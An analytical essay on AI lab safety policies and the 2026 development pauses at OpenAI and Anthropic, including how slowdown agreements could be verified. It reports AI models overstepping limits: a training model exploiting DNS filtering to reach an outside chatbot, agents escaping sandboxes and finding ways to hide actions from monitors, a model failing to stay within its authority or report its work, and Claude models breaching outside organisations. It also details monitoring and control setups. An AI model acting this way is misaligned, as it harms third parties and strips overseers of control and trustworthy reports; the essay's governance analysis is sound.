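An agreement also needs a limit that inspectors can measure. A cap on the share of computing power used for research would be difficult to verify, because the same chips can both serve customers and train models. Inspectors would need records of how the chips were used and a way to check that the records were complete. For a waiting period like Amodei's, they would need to know when a model finished training and when employees first used it in research. A company would reasonably want inspectors to check this without learning its methods, and a country would want the same protection from foreign inspectors.

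They would also have to detect cheating quickly. In Li Gan's model, a laboratory that secretly gains three months on two equal rivals raises its chance of winning from 33% to about 39%, and a secret lead of a year raises it to 55%. OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so outside inspectors are unlikely to spot a hidden training project at once.

Fudenberg and Koh examine this delay in a model of two companies that can each stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they push the technology only up to a limit, as long as the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further. If news of a stop travels slowly, each company's racing can keep the other racing until disaster, because a company that stops gets little response from its rival. If detection is fairly quick, both eventually stop, but they go past the limit for immediate detection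 by an amount that grows with the average delay.

Faster detection isn't always better in their model, because when the companies only moderately trust each other, it can tempt each to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If detection is faster still, stopping alone becomes safe enough. In practice, stopping first is less risky than in the model because the company can start again if its rival doesn't follow. An agreement could therefore let companies slow down in short stages and require an inspection of every participant before each further stage.

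## What laboratories' safety policies say and what the laboratories did

No law or treaty made a frontier laboratory slow down in 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down several times, and Mark Zuckerberg says Meta delayed a model. All three had written policies on when to stop, but the policies explain only part of what the companies did.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI looks for them in three areas and sets two thresholds in each.

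| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
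| AI self-improvement | Helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI has to add safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it has to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. This is the strictest promise in the framework, but OpenAI can end the halt by specifying those safeguards itself.

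The framework also leaves gaps. At the High level, the only specific requirement for self-improvement is tighter security, which is why GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating did not block its release. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle the risk of mass persuasion through other policies, so even an extremely persuasive model would not trigger a halt under the framework.

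OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no probability that would count as sufficient, so two honest reviewers could reach opposite decisions from the same test results. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the High threshold for cybersecurity was vague and that nobody could tell how much assurance against misuse would be enough.

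### Benefits, rivals and the final decision

OpenAI's test for release is based on how much risk remains after safeguards, not on whether the benefits outweigh that risk. The promise of a medical cure therefore can't formally make up for a weak safeguard. But OpenAI's leaders are allowed to accept whatever risk remains, and nothing stops them from considering benefits when they do.

If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

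Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of attempts to misuse a model and a rival's block 50%. OpenAI could then weaken its safeguards to block only 60% if it concluded that criminals would use the rival's model instead. Two companies with this clause could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. But one careless developer could lead all the others to weaken theirs almost to its own level.

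OpenAI's 2018 charter deals with a different kind of rival. In it, the company promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The two clauses are consistent, since OpenAI may loosen its safeguards in response to a careless rival and should stop racing a careful one. However, OpenAI decides which kind of rival it faces. In November 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely for business customers.

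OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on a release. A Safety Advisory Group first reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. A board committee oversees the process. The person with the strongest commercial reasons to release a model therefore also decides whether it is safe enough, which is a good argument for the outside authority that Amodei wants Congress to create.

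### Anthropic's changing promises

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It assigns models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic originally promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had not fully kept that promise when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the current policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests the company had promised.

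In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) had defended such revisions in advance. He compared early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases to find its faults. He suggested that critics pay less attention to missing rigour and more to how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the questions those policies leave open. This defence is sensible for technical details that nobody could have known in 2023, but weaker when a company drops a promise just as keeping it becomes burdensome.

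In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy again and removed its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a company that stops alone removes only part of the danger. But if the few months that usually separate American laboratories don't count as a significant lead, the condition for pausing will almost never hold. Transformer's headline nevertheless proved too pessimistic, because OpenAI paused twice within eight months, and in November Anthropic delayed a training run without citing any rule that required it.

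Both companies now have separate documents for legal compliance. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet California's rules and the European Union's code of practice. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, which includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. A company can therefore weaken internal commitments that are stricter than the law without necessarily breaking it.

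### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three laboratories wrote similar policies in 2025. Under its policy, Google DeepMind can widely release a model that has reached a critical capability level only after a corporate governance body approves a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. In the February 2025 version, the company warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

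Meta's policy of the same month required it to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk and to withhold one that posed a high risk. The policy counted a danger only if the model would "uniquely enable" it, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model could put Meta's below the threshold. Meta also said that it weighed benefits against risks, and it left the decision to its leadership.

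xAI set numerical limits in August 2025. Its models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons, and had to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. Outsiders can check such numbers more easily than a promise to minimise risk, but a model that lies 49% of the time would pass.

Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all wrote clauses into their safety policies that let a rival's behaviour affect their safeguards, and Anthropic did the same in 2026. Each clause is defensible alone, but together they mean that the written rules are likely to be weakest when competition is most intense.

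### The slowdowns of 2026

The next table lists the main cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, with the reasons the companies gave.

| Company and start | What it stopped or delayed | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
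| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments | Security and alignment work | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its frontier models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not stay reliably within its authority | Never released |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | A higher standard of safety | At least six weeks |
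| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse were not good enough | Until they improve |

Meta's delay is harder to assess. Zuckerberg said in September that the company had held back its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. A month earlier, PYMNTS had published a report headlined *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The delay could support Zuckerberg's view if Meta published what was wrong with the model, how long it took to fix and who checked the fix.

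### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI reacted to the July attack before reaching any finding about Astra. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each job separately and let some resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Its announcement said that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. In its framework, OpenAI had promised to halt until it specified sufficient safeguards, and it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. By 18 August, it still had not finished the update. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, and that OpenAI denied it was simply reacting to the Hugging Face attack.

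OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. RL is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Some Astra training continued because it already met the new security requirements, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to safer systems. OpenAI was writing these requirements while it decided which work could continue, though it could argue that they were the standard its framework demanded.

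The company used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and from one another, and to greatly expand its monitoring. It had not previously monitored every training run that used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped in July.

Under the new system, small detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

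OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. With a fixed supply of chips, a job that could previously generate 120 million tokens an hour would now generate about 100 million, a loss of one-sixth. Monitoring continues after a pause ends, so over a year it may slow research more than the two lost weeks did.

Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Amelia Glaese, who leads research and safety at OpenAI, said researchers would have to wait as long as it took to bring their training runs up to the new standard. At the same briefing, Pachocki said there was an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside the company. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it concluded that the model might be Critical. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful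 AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that some cybersecurity customers got access first and that Brockman said safety had to become the top priority.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

A real incident tested the new monitoring on 20 September. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), a model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that finds the addresses of websites, to consult an outside chatbot, which the task did not permit. The chatbot didn't identify the person and replied with a request for more information.

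The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic stop failed and confused the staff. The alert met OpenAI's 30-minute target, but the stop took about five times as long as the company had allowed for its most serious alarms. OpenAI had needed a week to trace the July attack to its own agents, so its detection had improved much more than its ability to intervene.

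OpenAI halted training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account, in which agents escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they should have been isolated. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

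OpenAI had kept a few connections to services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the agents found flaws in almost all of these services. OpenAI patched the software, added two independent barriers against the DNS route and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. Models now learn from stored copies of web pages. The attacks also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, so the pause led to a repair that helped other companies too.

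OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, saying the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authority or telling users what work it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks later, on 17 November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promised higher scores, better documents and token prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. Both GPT-6.2 models reached Critical in cybersecurity, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), so public safety depends on OpenAI's safeguards rather than on limits on what the models can do. To show that the delay had worked, OpenAI could publish how often GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 exceeded their authority on the same tasks.

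The day after the release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained the new procedure. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring in the research stage, when it knows least about a model's alignment. The company admits that these requirements slow its releases. The procedure is stricter than the 2025 framework because a model no longer has to reach a threshold to be reviewed. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the board committee may examine the decisions, but OpenAI does not promise in the post that they will examine every one.

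### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's summer pause came after Claude models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The company disclosed the breaches at the end of July, and a month later said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The November measures are different, because Amodei says no incident or credible concern about one caused them. He will delay pretraining of the next model beyond January if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

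The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh adds that the company's own models found many of them. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving over 100 more, including some of its most senior capability leads. These moves could slow capability research for longer than six weeks if the employees stay in their new jobs.

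Progress on Epoch AI's index is about 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points. This is a small part of the yearly gain but could be half of a three-month lead. The 14-day wait delays progress by about half a point at most, and less if researchers can use the previous model productively in the meantime. Safety and security teams may use the new model during the wait, which gives them a short head start over capability researchers.

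Anthropic's hold on new releases is open-ended, but it came soon after the company's November releases, so Anthropic will give up little until it has a better model ready or a rival's models overtake the ones it sells. Amodei calls all these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company can drop them without breaking a promise.

### What evaluators can see

According to Punto Informatico, six METR researchers have been embedded at Anthropic as evaluators since mid-October, with access to new Claude models and privileges similar to those of employees.

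Mowshowitz says that access at Anthropic and OpenAI is still more limited than an employee's, partly because protecting intellectual property makes it expensive and annoying to arrange. Because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, readers also have to trust both organisations, even if METR's researchers know whether the conclusions are sound.

In a 2026 pilot, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs by 22 October.

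An evaluator who finds a fault but can't test the repair hasn't finished the inspection. The companies also make the final decision on training and release, so the most evaluators can do is embarrass them. Contracts could improve this without a new law. For example, a company could agree to let evaluators retest every serious fault before training resumes and publish the result without revealing trade secrets.

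### The White House Accord

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends some of these practices to more companies. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump in September.

Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that they don't break into other systems. Under the agreement, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The companies also promised to meet to write common standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as accepting that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

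These controls would have been useful at OpenAI in July, when nobody was monitoring the escaped model. But none of the four layers specifies when a company should stop training or withhold a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. A company can therefore choose an evaluator and a test that suit it.

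The government's other scheme is voluntary too. In June, Trump ordered a framework for reviewing advanced models before release, and officials finished it by 1 August. Semafor reported that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). By then, Anthropic had made its most cautious release without waiting for the review, restricting its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners.

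### Incidents, rules or revenue

Incidents best explain when OpenAI paused. It stopped risky jobs after it discovered its part in the July attack, and it stopped frontier training again when a model reached the internet in September. The 2025 framework didn't specifically require either pause, since neither depended on a model reaching a threshold. The White House Accord can't have caused the pauses, because both began before anyone signed it.

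OpenAI's own rules mattered more for Astra. Once OpenAI found that the model might meet the Critical threshold, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. Without thresholds, the company might have treated Astra like any other strong model. The rules did much less to stop development, because OpenAI wrote new requirements quickly enough to release the model within a month.

OpenAI had commercial reasons both to release GPT-6.1 Astra and to scrap it. The company was competing hard for business customers, and scrapping the model left it without its planned flagship for about seven weeks. But an agent that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, and a bank might stop using it after one unauthorised transfer. Because caution could also protect revenue here, the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved and only safety researchers feared.

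Commercial interests may have had more influence on how the slowdowns ended. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic announced its main delay 11 days after the debut, when it had already raised $81 billion. The timing suggests commercial motives, but OpenAI may simply have finished its safety work, and Anthropic may have announced its delay then because its next pretraining run had been due to start in November.

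Anthropic's delay is the best evidence that a company can slow down without an incident or a binding rule forcing it to. The delay also didn't frighten investors, as the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading doesn't show that investors approved of the delay, because Amodei published his plans for legislation at the same time and share prices move for many reasons. Anthropic will face a harder test in January if pretraining is ready to begin but the safety work isn't finished.

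Incidents are still the strongest explanation for the slowdowns, though the evidence is only a few cases from two companies that chose what to disclose. The July attack and the September escape left records that staff could find, and nobody died. Setting the pace this way is worrying because if a model behaved well until it could do irreversible harm, a company that slows down mainly after visible failures would have nothing to prompt it to slow down before then.
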